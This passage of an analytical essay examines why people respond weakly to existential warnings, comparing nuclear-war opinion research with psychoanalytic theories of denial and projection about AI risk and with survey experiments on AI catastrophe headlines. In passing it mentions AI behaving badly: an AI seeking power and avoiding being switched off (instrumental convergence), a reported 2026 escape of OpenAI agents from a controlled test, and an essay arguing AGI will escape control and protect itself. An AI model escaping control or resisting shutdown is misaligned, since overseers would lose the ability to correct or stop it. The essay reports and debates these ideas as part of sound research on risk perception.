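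People were less sure that a war would happen. On average they thought it fairly unlikely within ten years, but people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance within their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. But Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Powell notes in a master's thesis that such expectations peaked in 1982 and then declined. That may explain some of the difference, but the polls probably also asked different questions.

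People reported fear and sadness when interviewers asked about nuclear war, but they seldom worried about it otherwise. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, yet Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing". Hardly any wrote letters, signed petitions, joined an organisation or gave money.

These answers varied surprisingly little with education, income or political ideology. If people had failed to act because they lacked information, educated people should have been noticeably more worried and active. If people had been protecting their political group, as Kahan suggested they did over climate change, liberals and conservatives should have disagreed more.

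The high support for a freeze also fits poorly with Segal's claim about projection. Overpeck reports that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze and about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat, so many people must have held both views. Someone who saw the Soviet Union as wholly evil and the United States as wholly good might still want to limit Soviet weapons, but would have less reason to accept the same limits on American ones.

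Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, argued that the gap between belief and action was "not at all surprising", because most citizens do little beyond voting on any political issue, frightening or dull. If so, terror isn't needed to explain why they did little about nuclear weapons. Segal's supporters could answer that the end of the world ought to move people more than an ordinary political issue does. Fiske replied that an individual may have no realistic chance of preventing a danger, however enormous it is.

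She also warned researchers against assuming that everyone secretly shared their alarm. Psychologists who studied nuclear war were unusually worried about it, so they were tempted to conclude that people who seemed calm had suppressed their fear. Interviews with patients had found deep anxiety in some cases, but people who seek therapy may differ from everyone else.

Much of this evidence was poor. Fiske relied partly on unpublished papers, local surveys and studies of students, and later research has improved little on it. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened more than 18,000 records and found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War. They judged that most of this work was still scattered, one-off studies.

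### Who became an activist

Activists held much the same opinions as other Americans, though somewhat more strongly. The much larger difference was that activists thought about nuclear war more often, typically for several minutes a day. They also pictured it more concretely, imagining screaming people and miles of rubble rather than destruction in general.

The other large difference was efficacy. Activists believed that citizens working together could make a nuclear war less likely, and that they personally could help. They didn't expect to survive a nuclear war. Some studies found that they were angrier and more worried than other people but less hopeless. So fear of nuclear war didn't generally paralyse the people who felt it most.

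Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nuclear war was likely and nobody could prevent it, but that they could live through it. They had little confidence in political action, or even in their control over their own lives, but they still prepared because they thought preparing would work. People's willingness to prepare seems to have depended more on their faith in the particular action than on how powerful they felt in general.

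Activists also reported more support from their family and friends. Mrs. A's explanation for missing the CND meeting fits this finding, since she told Segal that she was afraid a friend would judge her for going. This social reason for inaction requires neither denial nor a death instinct. An invitation from a friend might have done more to get her to the meeting than an interpretation of her wish to destroy the world.

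However, these studies compared people who were already active with people who weren't. Activists may have joined because they felt capable, or come to feel capable after joining and seeing others work beside them. Going to meetings would also make anyone think about nuclear war more often. The comparison therefore can't show how much activism would grow if a campaign raised people's sense of efficacy.

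### What happened after *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about the effects of a nuclear attack on ordinary people in the American Midwest. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million. Anti-nuclear groups obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that the film would turn the public against government policy. Both sides expected viewers to act once they saw what nuclear war would be like.

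Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the night *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after the film. They found that it didn't change people's views on nuclear arms, and they saw no sign of a new mass campaign in messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support.

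Americans often rally round their president in a crisis, even one that threatens nobody at home, so the support need not have come from frightened people turning to a leader for protection, as a believer in Bion's theory might say. The survey may also have missed some of the effect, because ABC and the press had discussed the film for weeks, and that coverage may have changed some people's minds before the first interview.

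Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, avoided part of this problem by surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found that after the broadcast people thought more about nuclear war, even if they hadn't watched the film. People also felt less able to help prevent a war, rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched.

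Schofield and Pavelchak called the reactions "depressive", meaning passive and gloomy. This is almost the opposite of Klein's depressive position, in which people face their own aggression and can do something about it.

The loss of desire to survive makes Mrs. A seem less unusual. Even before the film, one person in the Pittsburgh telephone survey had said, "I hope I die with everyone else." Many people apparently thought a quick death would be better than life among the ruins. That view is reasonable and need not come from an unconscious wish for annihilation. Mrs. A went further only in wishing that the war would happen.

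A simple efficacy theory would predict that people who feel less able to help will be less willing to try, so the rise in intentions counts against it. Segal's account fits the rise better, because she believed people would act once they faced the danger. But the film and the publicity also made people think about nuclear war more often, and Fiske notes that people are generally more likely to act on attitudes they already hold when they are thinking about the subject. This explains the rise without assuming anyone had been in denial.

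The studies disagree about efficacy. Fiske's review, which covered many more studies of the film, concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's confidence in their own political influence and no effect on their policy preferences. The finding on policy preferences isn't good evidence that viewers resisted the message, because about three-quarters of Americans already supported a freeze and the film didn't recommend any policy.

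Some viewers rang an anti-nuclear telephone number given on television and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, though mostly to ask for information. The increased attention to nuclear war faded within several weeks. People may have briefly faced the truth and then gone back to disavowing it, but attention to most news stories fades just as quickly.

### Mass movements in an age of denial

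By the time Segal gave her paper, one of the largest protest movements of the century had formed. CND had dwindled in the 1970s but grew rapidly in the early 1980s. Women set up a peace camp at Greenham Common, a missile base in Berkshire, in September 1981, and in April 1983 protesters formed a 14-mile human chain there. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands marched in New York.

Segal could fairly reply that most people still did nothing. Even half a million marchers would have been about one in 460 Americans. But her theory doesn't easily explain why protest grew around 1980. Few people protested during the 1970s, although nuclear weapons could already have destroyed civilisation, and the death instinct presumably didn't weaken in 1980.

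Political events explain the timing better. NATO announced new missiles, officials talked about surviving a nuclear war, and American campaigners proposed a freeze that was easy to understand and support. These events made the danger more prominent and gave people something specific to demand. If they broke through the public's denial, that denial must have been weak enough for news to overcome.

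Accounts from Greenham show that some frightened people took action. Alice Cook, an activist, asked readers of CND's magazine to send her their dreams about nuclear war, and she and Gwyn Kirk published many of them in 1983. The dreamers often described being frozen or searching helplessly for their children. Cook and Kirk interpreted the frozen feeling as a wish to block out reality, much as Segal might have done. But they also reported that many of the women had since joined the peace movement.

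Proctor quotes another woman, whose nightmares were so vivid that she was afraid to go to sleep. They continued after she joined CND, but she never had another after taking part in a peace camp in Wales. Cook's volunteers and this woman aren't typical of the public, but they were terrified before they acted, and the terror didn't stop them. The woman's relief came from acting with other people, whereas Mrs. A's came from an interpretation in private.

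### What low efficacy leaves unexplained

Segal knew that people felt helpless, but she thought their helplessness was partly a defence, because people who project all the power to destroy onto governments also give up responsibility for what governments do. If she was right, a low sense of efficacy is a symptom of denial and can't be a rival explanation for it.

*The Day After* provides a rough test of this idea. If people feel powerless because they are avoiding the danger, they should feel more capable after being made to face it. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers felt less capable, and Fiske's larger review found no change. It seems more likely that most people felt powerless because, as individuals, they had almost no power over the danger.

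The way people imagined nuclear war fits the theory better. Segal claimed that people refused to visualise it, and in surveys their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content. They also mentioned ruined buildings more than human suffering, while survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely about suffering. Low efficacy doesn't predict any of this. But people usually use general terms to describe things they have never seen, and respondents may have been reluctant to describe burned bodies to a stranger on the telephone.

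The best evidence for a psychological defence is that people worried little about nuclear war. Feeling helpless can explain why they didn't act, but not why they felt calm. Fiske compared the average American to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying, believed she could do nothing about it and seldom worried. Some people who knew her thought she was brave, and others thought she was in denial.

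The comparison exaggerates the puzzle, because a cancer patient faces her risk within a few years. A one-in-three chance of nuclear war spread evenly over 40 years is about 1% a year, roughly the chance that a 60-year-old American will die in the next 12 months. Most people that age spend little time worrying about it. Some respondents may also have said "one in three" or "fifty-fifty" because they had no idea how likely war was.

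Some people stayed calm even though they took the danger seriously. One study that Fiske reviewed identified a group of "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it. They reported little anxiety and believed they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They may have been controlling their fear, as in Witte's model, or they may have come to terms with a danger they couldn't change, as many people do with their own mortality. The researchers would have needed to follow them over time and find out whether they had ever been afraid to know which explanation was right.

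## Psychoanalytic explanations of the response to AI warnings

Psychoanalysts and campaigners have both argued that people unconsciously defend themselves against warnings about AI. This may be true of some people, but there is little evidence for it so far. Segal at least described a patient who was obsessed with nuclear war, whereas writers on AI have mostly relied on analogies or on what they have noticed in public debate. Others have used similar psychological ideas to dismiss the people who give the warnings.

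### Denial

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, says in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that most people first respond to warnings with "ridicule, denial and disbelief". They expect to grow old, and they assume that clever people in charge will keep them safe. A warning of extinction contradicts both beliefs, which is uncomfortable, so they look for another reason for scientists to give it. They may decide that technology companies are paying the scientists, or that the scientists belong to a cult.

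PauseAI thinks these theories appeal to people mainly because they are comforting. But it admits that AI companies often lie, that many people in AI safety work for those companies, and that billionaires fund the research. Anyone who knows this has grounds for suspicion unrelated to comfort. PauseAI also lists obstacles that aren't psychological defences. The arguments are technical, and every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. Some worried people keep quiet to protect their reputations. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried.

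The group's account of fear doesn't fit well with its account of denial. It says that superintelligent AI, unlike heights or large animals with sharp teeth, triggers none of our instinctive fears, and that people often become afraid only after thinking about it for a long time. If they laugh at the warning before they are afraid, the laughter isn't protecting them from a fear they feel. A psychoanalyst could reply that the fear is unconscious, but would then need evidence of it other than the laughter.

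PauseAI also compares the public to people in disasters, who often carry on as normal. Survivors of the 9/11 attacks waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers, and about 1,000 people shut down their computers or finished other office tasks first. But their delay doesn't show that they were too frightened to face the truth, because many of them can't have known how serious the danger was, and people who have been through enough fire drills learn that most alarms are false.

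PauseAI's best evidence is Yoshua Bengio's account of himself. Safety researchers had warned about AI for years before he took them seriously. He later explained that it is hard for the ego to accept that decades of work might endanger humanity, and added, "I didn't want to think too much about it." This sounds more like avoidance than denial, since he describes turning away from the question rather than rejecting the answer. He may misremember his motives, and AI also became much more capable in those years, which gave him a better reason to worry. But he had a lot to lose by accepting the warning, and he admits that this influenced him. Most people have not spent decades building AI, so his explanation doesn't obviously apply to them.

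In RediscoveringPsychoanalysis' *Artificial intelligence as the fourth great blow to human narcissism*, the psychoanalyst Barnaby Barratt adds AI to the three blows that Freud said science had dealt to humanity's self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that people descend from animals, and Freud himself showed that unconscious forces govern the mind. Barratt considers AI a far worse blow because it may wipe out the species within our lifetimes. He thinks the public is not alarmed enough and says there is no room for "denialism".

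Barratt thinks Freud exaggerated how much the earlier blows hurt people's pride. The sun still seems to rise in the east, and visitors to a zoo still feel superior to the animals. If people can ignore Copernicus because the sky looks the same as before, they may ignore AI warnings because their own lives look the same, whether or not the warnings hurt their pride.

The charge of denial also depends on the danger being beyond reasonable dispute. Barratt says that even the most optimistic experts put the chance of extermination at 10% to 20%. This is wrong, because Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their colleagues know the field and think extinction very unlikely. Someone who agrees with them disagrees with Barratt but may not be in denial. He offers no patients or surveys as evidence, only the comparison with Freud. He also calls AI development unstoppable, which is likely to produce the denial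 he complains about if Witte's model is right.

### Splitting

Messina's *From Chatbots to Cyber Ops*, an essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association, uses Klein's theory of splitting to explain the behaviour of AI systems and the companies that make them. It isn't about people who ignore warnings. Its main example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in 2024 responded to requests for pictures of America's founding fathers with images that included Black and Native American women. Google suspended the feature after a public outcry, and Messina sees this all-or-nothing response as splitting.

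A simpler explanation is that companies often withdraw a faulty product while they repair it. Google later relaunched the feature with better historical accuracy. Messina also finds splitting in AI systems that sort people into rigid categories, but this can only be a metaphor, because these systems have no painful feelings to keep apart.

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, Bratton, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, sorts reactions to AI into the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He puts people who expect an AI catastrophe under depression. He writes that the same person often swings between ecstasy and despair about AI, and that audiences who applaud the promise of salvation applaud even harder when it turns into a prophecy of doom.

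Bratton observes that AI appears in public debate only as a saviour or a destroyer. This looks much like splitting, although he doesn't use the term. He hasn't counted how common the pattern is, and he calls his scheme "mere typology", not a psychological diagnosis. Audiences may also just enjoy dramatic predictions of any kind.

Someone who says that AI might cure most diseases or might kill everyone is not necessarily splitting. A very powerful technology could do either, and a person who keeps both possibilities in mind is doing what Klein thought people in the paranoid-schizoid position can't do. Pollsters could look for splitting by asking separate questions about how large AI's benefits and dangers might be. If splitting is common, few people should say that both are large.

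### Submitting to AI like a child

A second essay from the American Psychoanalytic Association, Grose's *AI and Self-Erasure*, comes closer to explaining why people do nothing. Grose bases his explanation on transference, in which people carry feelings from childhood over to someone or something new. He argues that a powerful technology unconsciously reminds adults of being small in a world of powerful grown-ups. He notices that knowledgeable people often pause, as if overwhelmed, when they mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as a human. He imagines them thinking that once AI is smarter than us, it will be justified in having power over us.

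Grose calls this submission "self-erasure". He sees the same exhaustion in American support for Donald Trump, as though people were telling both Trump and AI, "you take over, this is too much for me." He traces the exhaustion to the loneliness of modern life, which the German sociologists Ferdinand Tönnies and Max Weber described more than a century ago. People who had submitted in this way would presumably not campaign against AI, even if it terrified them.

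Apart from the comparison with politics, Grose's evidence is his interpretation of a pause in conversation, but the speaker may have paused because the question was hard. Grose also confuses the claim that superintelligent AI could take power with the claim that it would deserve to. People who warn about it usually mean the first, and they can fear that outcome without believing the second.

The polls don't suggest that the public is ready to surrender to AI either. A large majority of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, which people who longed for AI to take over would be unlikely to ask for. Grose could reply that the wish is unconscious, but he would still have to explain why it has so little effect on what people say they want.

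### Projection as a charge against those who warn

The most prominent claims about projection concern the people who issue AI warnings rather than those who ignore them. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of a dangerous AI whose task was to pick strawberries. He thought that technology billionaires expect AI to stop at nothing because that is how they run their own companies. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his charge that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

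Chiang didn't use the word "projection", but the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recognised the idea and criticised it in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that he is very reluctant to conclude that a patient is projecting unless he knows them very well. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is the one who unconsciously hates them, and are then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing the children.

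Alexander's other objection is that anyone can find a resemblance between a theory and the people who hold it. He made up a parody in which physicists believe in black holes because physics departments suck up money that should go to the arts. The parody sounds almost as plausible as Chiang's argument, even though black holes exist. Alexander also pointed out that the fear of superintelligent AI started with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

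Chiang supported his claim about what billionaires unconsciously think only with an analogy between companies and machines. Some of Alexander's readers thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly attacking capitalism, which is a fair defence of the essay as a whole but doesn't support the claim about billionaires.

Steven Pinker's version is easier to test because it doesn't depend on anyone's unconscious. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", by which he means the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. Natural selection made some male primates want to dominate others, but engineers don't need to build that desire into a machine. Pinker is accusing people of reasoning wrongly from humans to machines, whereas projection in the psychoanalytic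 sense would mean that they were disowning their own wish to dominate.

A reader in the discussion *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that Pinker ignores instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off. Such an AI might therefore seek power without any lust for domination. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes Pinker's reply to arguments of this kind. He says that a system that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build it and put it in charge.

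Evidence about machines can help settle this disagreement. In 2015 Pinker thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would fail to build in safeguards, and he expected progress to be slow enough for them to correct mistakes. The escape of OpenAI agents from a controlled test in 2026 counts against his confidence in the safeguards, although it doesn't show that an AI would try to take over the world. No comparable evidence could settle whether Musk unconsciously fears himself, and his warning could be correct even if he does.

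### When every reaction counts as a defence

Psychoanalysts have also turned these ideas on one another. In *Fear and Prompting*, published in the Journal of the American Psychoanalytic Association, Langlois (2026) argues that therapists are in a "moral panic" about AI. On this view, they are splitting the human from the technological, much as colonialists divided themselves from the peoples they ruled. Langlois starts from the philosophical claim that technology has always been part of what makes us human, so it is a mistake to treat AI as wholly alien. The alarm is mostly about what chatbots will do to therapy, not about extinction. Therapists also have an ordinary reason for alarm, since chatbots may take their work.

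Barratt thinks that calm people are in denial. By Langlois's reasoning, an alarmed analyst such as Barratt might be splitting, and Grose would probably attribute some of his terror to transference. If calm and alarm can both be symptoms, we can't tell from someone's reaction to a warning whether they were being defensive. Psychoanalysts would have to establish how an undefended person would react, and that depends on how dangerous AI really is, which they can't determine through psychoanalysis.

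A. Nobody, an author on the Effective Altruism Forum, took this reasoning to an extreme. Their essay *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* argued that AGI will inevitably escape human control, and that even if it shared human values at first, it would eventually change its own goals, then protect itself and act independently. When readers showed little interest, A. Nobody wrote another essay, which claimed that people were rejecting the "emotional consequences" of the logic rather than the logic itself.

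The essay lists typical responses such as "There are too many unknowns" and "It's too soon to say anything is inevitable." The author says these are all psychological defence mechanisms, not logical objections. But saying that too much is unknown is a logical objection to a claim that an outcome is inevitable. A reader could also doubt a particular step. An AI that wants something has a good reason not to change what it wants, since it would then be less likely to get what it originally wanted.

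In a follow-up, *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, the same author, posting as funnyfranco (2025), reported that the original essay had scored −13 and received no comments on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The author took this as a sign that readers were avoiding the argument. But readers often vote down an essay they find weak and move on, so their silence fits both explanations equally well. One expert cited the repair of the ozone layer as an example of countries working together against a global danger. The author dismissed this as a failure to engage, although it directly challenged the claim that such cooperation is impossible.

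In the comments, the author suggested that anyone who downvoted the new essay without explaining why was illustrating the resistance it described. The philosopher David Thorstad then gave his reasons. He disliked the essay's scepticism about academic rigour, and thought it was wrong to use quantum physics as an example of an idea that academics had resisted, because academics developed it themselves and accepted it after rigorous testing. The author thanked him for his "unintentional validation". Another commenter suggested that people simply didn't think the arguments were very good.

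funnyfranco also complained that Thorstad had ignored the new essay's central claim, that culture and institutions may be the real reason attempts to align AI with human values will fail. That is partly fair, since Thorstad had mentioned only two objections. But by this point silence, a brief objection and a reasoned objection had all counted as evidence of defence, and only agreement would not have. funnyfranco also said that the essays were a plea for someone to prove them wrong. There is no reason to doubt that this wish for criticism was sincere, but the theory would still explain all of the criticism away.

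### What would show that someone is being defensive

To diagnose psychological defence fairly, we need evidence that distinguishes it from mere disagreement. Three kinds would help.

One sign of psychological defence is that a person shows in another context that they know what they deny. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will surpass people at almost everything this century, a 40% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everyone would die if they did. Her figures imply a 12% chance of extinction by this route (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5). If she puts that chance at 1% when asked directly, she may be avoiding a conclusion that follows from her beliefs.

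Someone whose direct estimate of extinction risk is far below the product of her estimates for each step may also just be bad at multiplying. Researchers could check this by asking other people about a pleasant outcome with the same number of steps, such as AI surpassing people, finding a cure for most cancers, and the cure reaching everyone. If people's direct estimates fell far below the products for extinction but not for the cure, poor arithmetic couldn't explain the difference. Even then, some people might sensibly take the alarming product as a sign that their estimates for the steps were too high, so it would help to ask whether they wanted to revise them.

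If people examined unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence of the same quality, that would also be evidence of defence. Researchers could give everyone the same description of an experiment, but tell half of them that the AI resisted being switched off and the other half that it did not resist. Defensive readers should find more faults in the method when the result is alarming. Prior beliefs could produce the same pattern, so the researchers would need to compare people who started with the same beliefs but had different amounts to lose.

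The third kind of evidence is that people resist a warning less when they feel less threat to their sense of self, as in the self-affirmation experiments on health. Researchers could test the idea that AI hurts people's pride in being human by asking some readers to write about what they most admire in other people, such as kindness or courage, and seeing whether they then find a warning more believable than other readers do.

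### What psychoanalysts could say in reply

Psychoanalysts have a good answer to the complaint that their terms apply to both sides. They think everyone has defences, so they should expect to find them among people who warn about AI as well as people who ignore the warnings. Both parties to a lawsuit may be biased, and bias is still a useful idea, but pointing out the other side's bias won't decide the case. Barratt, Chiang and A. Nobody are wrong to treat a psychological explanation of a belief as a reason to reject it.

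Analysts could add that a good reason can also serve as a defence. A man may correctly judge that an argument for AI extinction risk is weak, and relief may explain why he never looks for a better one. A survey that asked only for his reasons would not reveal this. An analyst who saw him every week might notice that he follows AI news closely for his job but makes a joke and changes the subject whenever his daughter's future comes up.

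A case like this would be better evidence than anything psychoanalysts have offered about AI so far, especially if the analyst wrote down in advance what the patient would do if he were not being defensive. A second analyst could read the notes without knowing the first one's interpretation, to see whether the two agreed. But people who see a therapist because of AI are usually frightened of it already. To learn why others stay calm, analysts would have to study patients who sought help for something else and happened to mention AI.

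## Experiments with headlines and articles about AI catastrophe

People who read a warning about AI catastrophe usually become a little more concerned, at least for the next few minutes. Researchers have not found that these warnings backfire on average, but they have seldom checked whether the concern lasts or leads anyone to act.

Unlike a poll, a randomised experiment can show whether a warning made people worried or whether people who were already worried were more likely to notice it.

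### Headlines about the end of humanity

Critics of the *Statement on AI Risk* often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in the largest set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

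In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact, and in the third they used all three questions. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed participants' ratings.

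| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential risks** | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| **AI's capability to cause immediate harms** | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
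| **Impact of immediate harms** | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| **Likelihood of immediate harms** | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and if none of them were true, three or four tests would still come out below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted values allow for this. On the ten-point scale, for example, the p-value for existential risks was 0.04 before the adjustment and 0.25 after.

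The headlines fairly clearly made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the evidence is weaker on the ten-point scale. The rise on that scale was also proportionally smaller, since 0.31 is about 3% of the ten-point scale and 0.25 is about 6% of the five-point scale.

There was no consistent sign that warnings about existential risk distracted people from AI's immediate harms. People rated the impact of immediate harms lower in the second experiment, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms.

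A change of 0.28 points is modest. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is plausible for a five-point scale, someone who had read the headlines would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 57% of the time. An effect of that size is close to the average for fear appeals about health. The average change could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that about a quarter of readers moved up a full point while the rest ignored what they read.

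The capability question also leaves some doubt about what people had learned. A headline about AI destroying humanity implies that AI is very powerful, and a reader could accept this without thinking destruction more likely. That would explain why participants also saw AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the text of their article, Hoes and Gilardi give the size of the effect on existential risks only for capability, not for likelihood within ten years.

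### Why extinction and everyday harms got similar ratings for impact

In the third experiment, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms but about equal in impact if they happened. This is odd, since a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence would be far worse than more misinformation.

This result could be a sign of disavowal, which Weintrobe described as admitting a fact and then minimising its importance. But the limit of the scale is a simpler explanation. Someone who rates the impact of mass job losses at 8 out of 10 can rate the end of the world only two points higher. Some people may also have given a low rating to an outcome they found far-fetched, even though they were asked to suppose it had happened. Researchers could avoid the scale's limit by asking how many times worse one outcome would be than the other.

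### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, but not how frightening or hopeful the warning was. Johanna Roniger varied the tone in a survey of 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned them to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope.

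Participants then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the group that read nothing, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% in the group that read the fear article. If the four groups were equal in size, those shares are about 6 and 27 people out of 300, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

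The share of readers who called the risk extremely low (1 on the scale) was only a third as large after the frightening article as in the group that read nothing. This end of the scale is more relevant to motivated defence, because the share should have risen if the article had driven a minority of readers into denial. A few readers may still have become more resistant to the warning, but many more must have moved the other way.

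People found the fear article less credible than the others. Roniger concluded that the article raised perceived risk by making people afraid, and that its lower credibility partly offset this effect.

All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among people who had read the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Support for a six-month pause on some AI development was highest among people who had read the fear article. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and talk about them in the next six months.

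### Were the frightened readers defending themselves?

The fear article's lower credibility could be a sign of fear control, the defensive response in Witte's extended parallel process model. But readers might also have trusted the article less because it gave only one side, which is a sensible reason for doubt. Fear control should also have led readers to play down the danger, but those who read the fear article rated the danger highest.

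The results on regulation fit the model a little better. Roniger found that the hope article's advantage came at least partly from readers' belief that regulation would work, which is a form of response efficacy. However, an article about other people's safety efforts doesn't show readers that they can do anything about the problem themselves, so the hope article may have had little effect on self-efficacy.

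People who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause in AI development, while those who felt more afraid were more likely to. If experts seem to have the problem under control, there is less reason to stop development. A campaign urging people to demand drastic action could therefore weaken its case by reassuring them, but would strengthen it by convincing them that the action would work.

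At first sight, the hope article also tests for psychological defence, since it tests whether a remedy makes the danger more believable. Its readers rated the risk lower than readers of the fear article did, which seems to count against defence.

But the remedy in this article was also evidence that the danger was smaller. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and defensiveness is holding her estimate down. The hope article calms her enough to admit that the chance would be 15% without safety efforts. It also persuades her that those efforts will halve the risk, so she now answers 7.5%. Her estimate has fallen even though she is no longer defensive. To detect the drop in defensiveness, researchers would have to ask how great the danger would be if nobody tried to prevent it.

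### Only one article for each emotion

Roniger asked readers to interpret her results cautiously. This was her first study of the kind, and she had only a summer to write it. She said she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. The finding that fear raised perceived risk most is probably her most reliable, because the same pattern appeared in all her measures of existential risk.

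When she summarised the dissertation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, pointed out that she had used only one article for each emotion. Some other feature of an article could therefore have caused the differences. The fear article might have been less credible because it was frightening, or because it contained a clumsy paragraph. Recruiting more readers wouldn't solve this, since it would only measure the effect of that same article more precisely. Hoes and Gilardi's design is a little better, because each group read five headlines.

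Roniger asked people what they felt while reading so that she could separate the effect of emotion from the effects of the articles' other features. But as in the consensus experiments on AI, she couldn't assign the emotions at random, and people who already dreaded AI would probably feel more fear while reading and also rate the risk higher.

### Asking the same people before and after

Some researchers have surveyed the same people before and after they saw a warning, without a comparison group. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis, who showed articles and videos to 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. The material included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning and a short explanation from Vox. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to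 20.3%. The videos had more effect than the articles.

The size of this change roughly indicates how much people trust such warnings. To move from 13.5% to 20.3%, a reader would have to think a warning was about 1.6 times as likely to be issued if the danger was real as if it wasn't. The ratios for the two imaginary readers of the 2023 statement were 3 and 1.06, so the average participant was between them, closer to the suspicious one.

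That may still overstate how much their beliefs changed. People who give an estimate, watch a video called "LAST WARNING" and then estimate again can easily guess which way their answer is supposed to move. Georgiadis also asked people to rank events that could cause human extinction in the next century, and 40% on average ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Anyone who has just read about AI killing everyone is likely to think of AI, whether or not the article convinced them.

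The answers people gave before a warning may be more informative. In the comments on the summary, a member of the group reported that more than 90% of people named neither AI nor robots when asked for the three most probable causes of extinction. They typically named climate change, asteroids or pandemics. In early 2023, most people may have left out AI more because other dangers came to mind first than because they were avoiding the subject.

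The information-deficit model predicts that warnings will most change the views of people who know least about AI. In Georgiadis's study, people with a bachelor's degree changed their views more than those with other levels of education, which doesn't fit that prediction well. But a degree is a poor measure of what someone knows about AI, and some of the groups she compared must have been small.

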